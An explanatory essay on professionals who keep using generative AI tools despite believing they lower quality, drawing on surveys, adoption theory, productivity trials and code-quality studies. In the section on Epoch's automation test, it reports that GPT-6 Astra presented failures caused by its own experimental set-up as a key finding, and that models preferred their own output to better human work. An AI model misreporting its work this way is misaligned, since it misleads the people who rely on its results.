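# Why professionals keep using AI tools they believe lower the quality of their work

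## What does it mean to use a tool against one's own judgement?

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or images on request. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, such tools have spread through many kinds of professional work. Programmers write code with them, doctors draft patient notes, lawyers summarise documents and translators correct machine drafts. Many of these people like the tools, but others keep using them while believing that their work suffers. A programmer may think she writes better code by hand and still let the tool write most of her code, because her manager expects it or because her colleagues produce twice as much.

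Using a tool against one's own judgement means using it for a task while believing that the result will be worse than it would be without the tool. The definition depends only on what the person believes, and the person may be wrong. Whether professionals are right about AI is a separate question from why they act against their own view of it. Both questions matter most where a mistake can kill, as in a hospital or a cockpit. They also bear on the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, a concern among people who study the risks of AI. It holds that people could lose influence over society step by step, without any sudden takeover, as AI replaces their participation. People could limit this loss by no longer handing work to AI once the results disappoint them, but this safeguard is weaker than one might expect if professionals keep handing over work that they believe they do better.

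### Four beliefs that surveys mix

Someone who uses AI at work and reports doubts about it could mean at least four things:

- The output is worse than what I would produce myself.
- The output is unreliable unless I check it.
- The tool harms my profession, for instance by pushing down pay or copying colleagues' work.
- The tool harms my own skill, because I no longer practise.

Strictly speaking, a person uses an AI tool against her own judgement only if she thinks its output is worse than what she would produce herself. She could hold any of the other beliefs and still think that AI improves the piece of work she is doing today.

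*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026), a survey of 378 professional visual artists, includes a clear case of the strict kind. A marketing worker wrote that a former boss had announced that "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai". The worker said that every department that tried to comply found that AI did some things well enough and others much worse, and management still told them to use it. This is one free-text answer, from a survey that probably attracted people with strong feelings. Most of the artists disliked AI and did not use it. One illustrator gave up on image generators because they never produced anything usable. Another stopped after learning that the developers had taken artists' work without permission, an objection on behalf of the profession that would apply however good the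 images were.

Some professionals who doubt a tool's reliability use it but check its answers. For *Context Collapse* (2026), Moss, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals who often use generative AI, including a radiologist who consults a chatbot when a scan shows something unfamiliar. The radiologist hesitates to trust the chatbot, takes its suggestions as a starting point and then looks them up in a medical reference work. Employees in *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), a study of an AI tool that answers questions about personnel matters, also compared and checked answers, and kept other channels to fall back on. One participant described telling users that they were free to use AI "but the risk is on you". Such cautious use is consistent with the users' own judgement as long as checking restores the quality of the work, but not if they run out of time to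 check and keep using the tool anyway.

The belief that AI tools erode skill is about the future. A programmer may think the code she writes with AI today is excellent and still believe that the habit will ruin her skills.

Survey questions often blur these distinctions. "Do you trust AI?" mostly picks up doubts about reliability, and "Are you worried about AI?" could pick up any kind of concern. Some researchers separate the questions. *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025), for example, used one survey item for whether product managers trusted the tools, another for whether the tools improved the quality of their work, and a third for whether they had ethical concerns. The wording affects who counts as using a tool against their own judgement. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), about 9% of 161 practitioners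 disagreed that AI improved the quality of their work. Only they might count, even if some of the others doubt the tools' reliability or worry about the future of programming.

### Why the behaviour is puzzling

The standard account of why people adopt software hardly allows for someone who uses a tool she thinks makes her work worse. Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, built two six-item questionnaires, one measuring how useful people thought a program was and the other how easy they found it to use. He tested them in two studies with 152 users and four programs. Perceived usefulness correlated at 0.63 with how much people said they currently used a program and at 0.85 with how much they expected to use one in future. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) Ease of use had lower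 correlations, 0.45 and 0.59, and Davis's further analysis suggested that it matters largely because an easy program seems more useful. This work led to the technology acceptance model, which holds that people use what they find useful and that ease of use contributes mainly by increasing perceived usefulness.

These are correlations between answers that the same people gave about themselves, which tends to make the relationship look stronger than it is. Still, *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) repeated the central finding. It studied scientific and administrative staff using Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs, and found that perceived usefulness mattered more for acceptance than ease of use.

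The meaning of "useful" explains part of the puzzle. Davis meant the belief that a system would improve one's job performance, which is not the same as the quality of each piece of work. Someone whose employer counts finished reports can find a tool very useful and still think the reports it produces are rather poor.

Other people's expectations account for another part. Venkatesh and Davis (2000), in *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model*, followed 156 people at four organisations that were each introducing a new system. Use was voluntary at two of the organisations and mandatory at the other two. The researchers questioned people before the introduction, then one month and three months after it. They added social influences to the original model, chiefly the "subjective norm", a person's sense that people who matter to her think she should use the system. They also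 added judgements about the system itself, including the quality of its output. The extended model accounted for 34% to 52% of the variation in people's intentions to use the systems.

Social pressure can work in two ways in this model. It can change what a person believes, as when a respected colleague recommends the system and she takes the recommendation as evidence that it is useful. It can also change what she does without changing her belief, because her boss can reward or punish her. Venkatesh and Davis called this second effect compliance. They found that social pressure changed beliefs in both voluntary and mandatory settings. Its direct effect on intentions, separate from what people thought of the system, appeared only where use was mandatory and had faded by three months. Compliance is the effect that leads people to use a tool against their own judgement, since someone persuaded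 by her colleagues now believes the tool is useful.

The fading is hard to interpret. People may have come to like the systems, or they may have learned enough from direct experience to stop relying on what others expected. None of the four systems was a present-day AI tool, and the groups were small. But a separate field study supports the same conclusion on the main issue. *Do I really have to?* (Brown, Massey and colleagues, 2002) examined a bank that required its staff to use a new technology, and found that the relationships in the usual acceptance models changed when use was mandatory. This is to be expected, because an employee's use of a tool reveals very little about her opinion of it when she has no real choice.

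### A report writer's week

Much depends on what an employer rewards. In an invented example, a writer takes 10 hours to write a report unaided and rates its quality 9 out of 10. With AI, she takes 4 hours and rates the result 7. In a 40-hour week, she can write 4 reports without AI or 10 with it.

| What the employer rewards | Unaided | With AI | Better choice for the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality per report | 9 | 7 | Unaided |
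| Number of reports | 4 | 10 | With AI |
| The worst report of the week | 9 | 7 | Unaided |

If her manager counts only the number of reports, it is sensible for her to use AI, and she will, even though she thinks it makes every report worse. She may still use it if he also cares about quality. If he multiplies the number of reports by their quality, for example, the unaided week scores 36 and the AI week scores 70. The AI week would score lower only if the quality of its reports fell below 3.6.

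The table assumes that all reports of a kind are equally good, so the worst report is as good as the average one. In real work quality varies, and the worst report is worse than the average. If one unaided report in 50 contains a dangerous mistake, the chance of at least one in a week of 4 reports is about 8%. If AI raises the rate to one report in 20, the chance in a week of 10 reports is about 40%. Some of that increase comes from writing more reports, since ten reports at the old rate would carry a risk of about 18%.

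A weak piece of advertising copy does little harm, and good pieces make up for it. But nine excellent scan reports don't help a tenth patient whose tumour was missed, so organisations whose errors can kill people have to care about their worst work as well as their average. They also have to care about volume. If a hospital produces four scan reports instead of ten, six patients wait, and waiting can also be fatal. Using the faster tool is defensible when the delay would do more harm than the added mistakes, but a manager who only counts reports can't tell whether it would.

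The definition stops applying if the writer spends 3 extra hours checking each AI draft and this brings the quality back up to 9. She now needs 7 hours per report, finishes between five and six a week, and gives up nothing. She still distrusts the tool, but using it is fully consistent with her own judgement.

Second, suppose the report is due in 4 hours and no extension is possible. Without AI she would hand in a rushed report of quality 5, so the AI report, at 7, is the best she can do, and her objection is to the deadline. She uses the tool against her own judgement only if she could still write the ten-hour report by, for example, working late or missing a target. In practice this can be hard to judge, since people disagree about how much hardship an option can involve and still count as a real one.

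### What pushes people towards the weaker report

Three pressures can make it prudent for a writer to choose the ten-report week even if they would prefer the other one. The most direct is an AI mandate, in which an employer requires staff to use AI. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a medical-device company that required 200 queries a month under threat of a fine, and they classed 31% of the queries as repeated or off-task. Deadlines and workload take away the time that the better method needs. At the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), the load of code changes per human reviewer roughly doubled as AI came to write most of them. Competition puts anyone who abstains alone at a disadvantage. In *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026), software engineering researchers who use generative AI reported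 feeling pressure to use it to stay relevant and win funding.

### Automation bias, override and deskilling

Researchers who study people working with machines use three further terms for things that resemble use against one's own judgement or follow from it.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act describes automation bias as a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output, and provides for the people who oversee high-risk systems to stay aware of it. A person with automation bias believes the tool too readily, whereas someone who uses a tool against her own judgement doesn't believe it, or at least rates its work below her own. Warnings may help with automation bias, but they are useless to someone who already has doubts and lacks the time or permission to act on them. Even for automation bias, awareness may not be enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis,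 points to the tool's design and the context of its use as causes, and finds that the Act does not deal with them adequately. The same person can also experience both conditions. A radiologist may distrust a tool in general and still, at the end of a long shift, accept one of its wrong readings without checking it properly.

An override is a professional's decision not to follow a tool's recommendation. Under Article 14, an overseer should be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to decide not to use the system in a given situation. An employee may have one of these freedoms without the other. A doctor whose hospital requires her to consult a diagnostic tool, but lets her overrule it freely, loses some time and may get frustrated, but her diagnosis need not get worse. If she has to justify overruling the tool in writing and discuss it with her supervisor, she may start accepting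 recommendations she thinks are wrong, to the patient's detriment.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a tool does the task. An experienced translator who only corrects machine drafts may slowly lose the ability to write a fluent page from scratch, and a trainee who starts with machine drafts may never gain it. How much deskilling AI causes is an empirical question, but if it does cause some, that changes the comparison between aided and unaided work that the definition depends on. Suppose that after two years of AI drafts the report writer's unaided work has slipped from 9 to 7. She now gives up no quality by using the tool, so her judgement and behaviour agree. In a survey she would look like a contented user, although her reports are no better than when she complained about them.

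## How common is it, and in which occupations?

Many professionals use AI while distrusting its output or fearing for their field, but far fewer think it makes their own work worse. When researchers ask people directly about the quality of their work, roughly one in ten give an answer that might indicate this belief. The estimate is rough because most large surveys cover trust or the future of an industry, and hardly any include a question on whether a piece of work would have been better without the tool.

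### Software developers

The best-known figures come from the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers. The 2025 survey received more than 49,000 responses from 177 countries. That year, 79% of developers were using AI tools, up from 62% in 2024 and 44% in 2023 (*A look back before we look forward*, 2026). Yet 46% did not trust the accuracy of the output (*2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low*, 2025). Two-thirds reported spending more time fixing AI code that was almost right, and *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) links this complaint to the fall in trust.

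A year later the picture seemed to have reversed. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), with 30,903 responses, put trust in AI's output at more than 87%, "a huge increase from 31% last year". But the company had changed the question. In 2025 people rated how far they trusted the accuracy of AI output. In 2026 they chose from statements about when they trust it:

| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 people |
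|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not for important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, important decisions included | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

The 87% is the sum of the four answers that express any trust, even if only for low-risk tasks. A developer who checks all AI code because she thinks it is often wrong would have counted as distrustful in 2025, but in 2026 she could tick the first answer and count as trusting without having changed her mind. So the two figures can't show whether trust rose, or by how much.

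Answers to Stack Overflow's question about general attitudes to AI tools were steadier. In 2026, 62% of respondents viewed the tools favourably and 21.5% unfavourably, up from 59.7% and 20.4% the year before, which left slightly fewer people in the middle.

The 12% who do not trust AI for most work tasks may well be using it against their own judgement. But some of them may use it only for the few tasks where they do trust it.

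### The game industry

People who make video games use AI less and dislike it more. The Game Developers Conference's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026) surveyed more than 2,300 people in the industry. Of these, 36% used generative AI as part of their job, and 52% thought it was having a negative impact on the industry, up from 30% in 2025 and 18% in 2024.

GDC changed its survey in 2026 and warns that reliable comparisons with earlier years will have to wait until 2027. Among other changes, it included more investors, marketers and support staff. Business staff tend to like AI more than developers do, so this change should have made the 2026 result less negative. The rise is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

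Opinions and use of AI both vary with a person's role and seniority. Negative views were most common among visual and technical artists (64%), designers and writers (63%) and programmers (59%). Only 7% of all respondents saw a positive impact, compared with 19% of executives and 19% of people in business operations. Upper management used AI more (47%) than studio directors (36%) or people in lower positions (29%). The people who decide whether a studio adopts AI therefore tend to view it more favorably than the people who would have to work with it.

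A senior artist in Ukraine wrote: "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired." The artist is clearly using AI unwillingly, but "theft" is not a complaint about quality. Only about 6% of respondents in the survey said their company made AI tools mandatory, while 28% said the tools were optional.

Most of the use is also far from the work that people in games care about most. Of those who use AI, 81% use it for research or brainstorming and 47% for e-mails and similar chores, but only 19% for generating game assets such as images. A designer might think that AI art is ruining games and still ask a chatbot to tidy up her e-mails. That may be a little inconsistent, as a marketing manager in Canada admitted of a similar habit, but the designer doesn't believe she is making her own work worse.

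### Do the same people hold both positions?

News reports often put two such totals side by side, as if they described a single group of conflicted users. Two totals alone can't establish that, but they do set limits. Imagine 100 developers, of whom 79 use AI and 46 distrust it. Only 21 don't use AI, so at most 21 of the distrustful developers can be non-users. The remaining 25 must be users. In general, if a share *A* of people use a tool and a share *B* doubt it, then

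*A* + *B* − 100% ≤ share who do both ≤ the smaller of *A* and *B*.

If the two percentages add up to less than 100%, the lower limit is zero. For Stack Overflow in 2025, the share is between 25% and 46%, provided that the same people answered both questions. For the game survey, the percentages are 36% and 52%, so the share could be anything from 0% to 36%. If people's opinions were unrelated to whether they used AI, it would be about 19% (0.36 × 0.52). The actual share is probably lower, since executives and business staff use AI more and are less critical of it.

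The calculation is more informative where both percentages are high. The Solidity Developer Survey 2025, which covers programmers who use a blockchain language, found that 88% used AI at least monthly and 45% distrusted its output. *Journalists embrace AI despite rising concerns and threat to jobs, report reveals* (2026), from the press-release distributor Medianet, reports that 54% of 803 Australian journalists surveyed in January 2026 used generative AI and 93% were concerned about its effect on the integrity or quality of journalism. The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* reports that 56% of a broadly representative sample of 1,004 British journalists, surveyed between August and November 2024, used AI at least weekly and 62% saw it as a large or very large threat to journalism.

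| Survey | Use AI | Doubt | Both, at least | Both, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | 79% | 46% distrust its accuracy | 25% | 46% |
| Solidity, 2025 | 88% | 45% distrust its output | 33% | 45% |
| Reuters Institute, 2024 | 56% | 62% see a large threat | 18% | 56% |
| Medianet, 2026 | 54% | 93% worry about quality | 47% | 54% |
| GDC, 2026 | 36% | 52% see harm to the industry | 0% | 36% |

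It is better to compare each journalist's use of AI with their view of it, as the Reuters Institute did. Journalists who used AI every day were less worried than others, but 48% of them still saw it as a large threat to their profession, while 45% saw it as a large opportunity. The survey doesn't show whether using AI reassured people or whether less worried people were more willing to use it.

Even this comparison is about the profession, and the most common uses of AI were modest. Among the journalists, 49% used AI at least monthly for transcription or captions, and only 10% used it to write first drafts.

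### What people say about their own work

Many people who doubt a tool's accuracy still think it improves their work. *The Illusion of Relief* (2026) surveyed software practitioners from October 2025 to January 2026. In the survey, 86% reported that generative AI had improved their development process, and 64% said that it hallucinates or fabricates facts. If the same people answered both questions, at least half held both views. Presumably they think they catch enough of the errors for the tool to help overall.

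Direct questions about quality identify far fewer dissatisfied people:

- **Software practitioners.** In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, 82% agreed that AI improves the quality of their work, against the roughly 9% who disagreed. Junior staff were about as positive as everyone else.
- **Software teams.** DORA is a Google research programme on how teams build software. In its 2025 survey, 59% reported that AI had a positive influence on code quality, according to Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025). Another 30% saw no impact, as TechRepublic's *Google DORA Research* reports. That leaves about 11% for all other answers, including "worse".
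- **Product managers.** In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, 72% believed that generative AI improves the quality of their work. Some 30% had ethical concerns about using it.
- **Teachers.** The polling company Gallup surveyed 2,232 teachers at American public schools in March and April 2025. Ash (2025), in *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year*, reports that between 57% and 74% of those who used AI for a task said that it improved the quality, depending on the task. At most 16% said that quality fell.

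The figure of one in ten comes from these answers. It could be too high, because many of the 9% who disagreed that AI improves their work may think it makes no difference. It could also be too low if people judge AI by their overall experience. A programmer who finds that AI improves most of her work but spoils her documentation might still use it for documentation because her team does. Most surveys would count her as satisfied, even though she is using AI against her own judgement for that task. Gallup avoided this problem by asking about each of nine tasks separately. The share of teachers who thought AI made at least one of their tasks worse could therefore be well above 16%.

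Gallup asked only users to rate each task, so its quality figures exclude people who have given up on AI. That suits a count of people who keep using the tools despite their doubts, but it makes the tools look better than they would if everyone who had tried them gave a rating. Gallup also found that weekly users rated quality higher than monthly users did, which we would expect if disappointed teachers use AI less.

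Teachers may be unusually free to stop using AI tools. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Ash and Senseman, 2026) reports that only 18% of the 2,069 teachers Gallup surveyed in February and March 2026 had received any formal guidance from school administrators on using AI. This suggests that many teachers can drop a tool that produces poor worksheets, though they may still be under pressure to use AI. The share of unwilling users should be higher where employers insist on AI. None of these surveys of work quality covers doctors or lawyers, so the one-in-ten figure may not apply to them.

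### Output that nobody checks

In a large international survey published in 2025 by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees said they had used AI output in their work without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI (Melbourne Business School, *Key findings on AI at work and in education*). Half felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI. Even so, 58% said AI had improved the quality of decision making.

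The 66% is less alarming than it sounds because it includes anyone who has done this even once, from someone who pasted in a single unread summary to someone who never reads the output. The figure also doesn't show why people skipped the check. Some will have trusted the tool too much, which is automation bias. Others will have had doubts but no time, and they are the ones who may have used the tool against their own judgement.

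Programmers report similar habits. Only 25% of the 116 respondents in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) said that they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and some 93% had let AI solve a problem that they then did not understand. Those who read less carefully more often reported accepting code that turned out to have bugs (a correlation of −0.53). Both measures are self-reported, and careless readers may miss bugs that careful ones would notice, in which case the true relationship is stronger.

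These habits affect how to interpret Stack Overflow's 2026 results, in which nearly half of respondents trust AI when they can easily verify the output. That is sensible if they then verify it, but the question was about whether they could, so the result doesn't show how many do.

### Who answers and who pays

Stack Overflow recruits survey respondents mainly through its own website, blog and e-mail list, and they choose whether to take part. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that the results may not represent developers worldwide, because frequent visitors are more likely to see the survey. The results could well be too negative about AI, because the developers happiest with it may have stopped visiting the site. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% said that they visit the site less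 for simple questions now that they can ask AI.

A large sample does not correct this. GDC's margin of error of 3 percentage points covers random sampling error but not a skewed pool of respondents, and GDC acknowledges that North Americans and Western Europeans are over-represented. Gallup recruited its 2,232 teachers from a randomly selected panel built to represent US public-school teachers, so its survey is better evidence about teachers than Stack Overflow's 49,000 responses are about programmers.

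Most of the sponsors also have a commercial interest in the results. Google sells AI coding tools, so it benefits when developers report better code. Stack Overflow markets its archive of human-written answers as a way to make AI more trustworthy, so it benefits from doubts about AI. Sonar, which surveyed 1,149 developers for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), also benefits from those doubts because it sells software for checking code. Medianet distributes press releases, and its survey also found that they had become Australian journalists' top source of stories.

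None of this means that the companies invented their numbers, since a sponsor has more influence over which questions people answer and which result becomes the headline than over the answers themselves. For example, within about 15 months, Stack Overflow announced that trust in AI was at an all-time low and then that it had hugely increased, while answers to its question on general attitudes barely changed.

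### Where the gap is widening

The clearest change is among Australian journalists. In Medianet's 2024 survey, 37% used generative AI and 88% were concerned about its effect on journalism, so between 25% and 37% were both users and concerned. By January 2026, that range was 47% to 54%. The ranges don't overlap, so the share of concerned users grew, provided the two samples are comparable. Use is spreading among journalists elsewhere too. In a survey of nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets, the share who don't use AI fell from a third to a fifth in a year (Abramo, 2026, *Journalists using AI to save time but don’t want AI-generated pitches*).

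Opinion in the game industry has turned sharply against AI, but without comparable figures on use, it is hard to say whether more people are using it reluctantly or more people just oppose it.

Surveys of programmers conflict on whether trust in AI is rising. Between 2024 and 2025, trust in AI's accuracy fell from 40% to 29% in Stack Overflow's surveys. But TechTarget (2025) reports that the share of DORA's respondents with little or no trust in AI fell from 39.2% to 30% over the same period, which would mean that trust rose. That improvement is doubtful, because TechTarget also reports that 87.9% of respondents trusted AI at least somewhat in 2024. The two figures for 2024 add up to 127%, so at least one of them must use different categories.

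Experience with AI seems to reduce some doubts more than others. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) compares 171 programmers who use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, with 65 who don't. Programmers with more experience of agents trusted them more and were less likely to think the enthusiasm was exaggerated. But 58% of respondents worried about becoming too reliant on AI tools, and heavy users worried just as much as light users.

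Developers may also be growing more disappointed with AI's practical benefits. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by Atlassian, which sells software to development teams. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Such a large drop could partly reflect a different mix of respondents. If the drop is real, many developers now save less time in return for whatever quality they believe they give up.

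## Are professionals right that AI lowers quality?

To know whether AI has made a piece of work worse, a professional has to compare it with the version she would have produced without it. People can get this comparison badly wrong, and in the best-known experiment they judged AI too favourably. Even so, the roughly one in ten who report worse work are probably right about some tasks, especially open-ended ones. Their belief is harder to defend for well-defined tasks, because the tools have improved a lot since early 2025.

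### A trial in which developers misjudged their own speed

METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, ran this experiment between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The group recruited 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. These were large projects, averaging 1.1 million lines of code.

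Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a reported bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI for each task. Developers could still choose not to use AI when it was allowed. Most worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and developers needed 19% more time when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning researchers 38%.

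The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But they misjudged how AI affected those times. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the tool, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might be why it felt faster.

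The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been very small. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed, including the size of the projects and how well the developers knew them. AI slowed developers more on the tasks they knew best. In a different setting, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and found that AI made them about 21% faster, though with a wide confidence interval (*How much does AI impact development speed?*).

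In METR's trial, which also measured speed, the finished code seemed about equally good with and without AI. The projects had strict reviewers, and developers spent about as long on corrections after review with AI as without it. When using AI, they apparently kept the quality up by taking longer. Under a tight deadline, the same tool might have lowered the quality of their work.

The developers in the trial overestimated the tool, so their mistake is a poor reason to dismiss people who complain about it, although the trial is often taken as proof that professionals can't judge AI. If anything, the mistake suggests that some satisfied users are worse off without knowing it, and opinion surveys wouldn't identify them.

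### A second experiment in late 2025

In August 2025 METR started a second experiment, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first one. METR (2026) reports these results:

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
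| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Its main worry is that the people and tasks most suited to AI were missing. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than these figures, but it can't say by how much.

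A reanalysis suggests that the developers had some sense of which tasks AI helps with. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates time savings of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. A professional could therefore be wrong about AI's overall effect and still have a useful sense of which tasks to keep away from it. Judgement about tasks matters more here than judgement about the overall effect, because a professional who uses AI against their own judgement does so on a particular task.

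People may also fail to notice changes in how they work. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, analysed two years of activity logs from 400 developers who used AI and 400 who didn't. The AI users wrote substantially more code and deleted significantly more. In a separate survey of 62 developers, respondents reported higher productivity but little change in anything else, including how often they edited their code. This suggests that a survey could miss a good deal of rework, although the survey and the logs cover different groups and so don't prove that anyone misperceived their own work.

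### Does the code get worse?

*When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026) summarises the most direct test of whether AI leaves bad code behind, an experiment with 151 professional developers. Some developers wrote code with AI and others without, and independent developers then built on it. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. They found no significant difference in maintainability, meaning how easily the second group could change the code. A small penalty or benefit could still exist.

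Two studies of real projects are less reassuring. The first, which Stolze and Strässle also cite, covered 302,600 commits (saved changes to code) attributed to AI in 6,299 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Quality problems that AI had introduced persisted and built up as technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder. Human programmers create technical debt too, so its persistence alone doesn't show that they would have written better code.

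The other study, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not. Adopters produced code much faster at first, but this gain faded. Warnings from automated code checkers increased and stayed high, and so did the complexity of the code, which seems to have contributed to the later loss of speed.

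These findings are compatible, for several reasons:

- **Accumulation.** An experiment follows a piece of code through one round of changes, whereas a real project goes through thousands. Suppose each AI-assisted change makes the next one 0.1% slower. No experiment of this size could detect that after one change, but after 500 changes the work would take about 65% longer.
- **Volume.** A project that produces more code will usually collect more warnings, even if each line is as good as before.
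- **Checking.** People in an experiment know that someone will examine their code. A busy project may accept changes that nobody has read closely.
- **Selection.** A search for commits attributed to AI misses developers who take a few suggestions, fix them and save the result under their own name. These may well be the more careful users.
- **Model generation.** Studies of a project's history necessarily include code from older models.

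The wider literature is just as mixed. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and found both improvements and risks, depending on the instructions to the AI, how well the task was specified and the developer's expertise. I expect two honest programmers to disagree about the same tool if one gives it small, well-specified jobs and the other gives it a vague request in an old codebase.

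### Office work outside software

Researchers have measured the quality of other professional work far less often. In one of the more demanding tests, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's progress, tried to automate its own jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, in October 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research project design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt without human help.

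Epoch's staff graded the results by the criteria they apply to one another's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, since Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if an employee had submitted it. The score also doesn't mean that AI saves 65% of the labour, because the models may have met the easier criteria and missed the hard ones.

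*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models given the test in November met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and struggle to pick out the key findings.

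The test supports the view that unedited AI work falls short of professionals' own, but it is weaker evidence about AI work that they edit. An employee who starts from a draft that meets 82% of the criteria may finish with something better than she would have written alone, if she can find where it fails the other 18%. She can't safely rely on the AI to find those failures, because the models in Hong's test preferred their own output to better human work.

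If the sender doesn't correct AI output, a colleague may have to. Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Harvard Business Review*, use "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. In their survey of 1,150 full-time employees in the United States, 40% said they had received some in the previous month, and recipients estimated that each instance took nearly two hours to deal with. Recipients had to guess that AI was responsible, and some bad work surely came from people alone. Still, the survey suggests that AI use can take up colleagues' time, which the sender can easily overlook when judging whether the tool helped. If she saves an hour on a report but three readers each lose half an hour working out what it means, the organisation loses half an hour overall, and she may sincerely report that AI helped.

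### Good averages can hide severe errors

One of Epoch's October tasks was to run a small experiment on AI models. GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the models' responses so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models can do. Hong and colleagues describe this as a flaw in the set-up. A report like that could earn a decent score for being clear, well organised and correctly formatted, even though its main conclusion was false.

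Average quality can rise even as the worst outcomes become more common. Suppose 100 reports would each score 7 for quality without AI. If AI raises 99 of them to 8 and lowers the other to 0, the average rises to 7.92. Where a single bad report can kill someone, the harm from that report may far outweigh the improvement in the rest.

Rare errors are also hard to measure. Suppose AI doubles the rate of severe mistakes from one task in 1,000 to two. A trial the size of METR's first, with 136 tasks in one group and 110 in the other, would have a 68% chance of containing no severe mistakes. Researchers would need about 23,500 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual standard of statistical significance. The experiments described above are far too small to rule out such an increase.

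Personal experience is also an unreliable guide. A professional who completes 500 tasks has a 39% chance of meeting at least one severe mistake at the lower rate and a 63% chance at the higher one. Many people would see no severe mistakes even if AI had doubled the rate, and others would see one even if AI had no effect on it. Whether AI has ever gone badly wrong for one person is therefore weak evidence about whether it is safe.

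### Worse pieces, more value?

Each piece of work can get worse while the total value rises, as in the report writer's ten-report week. Speed is a poor measure of that value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately how much faster they worked and how much more valuable their work was. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question's wording.

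METR had expected such a gap, because people use AI for things they would otherwise not have bothered to do. A researcher might spend an afternoon building an interactive dashboard that would have taken her weeks by hand. That counts as weeks saved, but the dashboard may hardly matter to her project.

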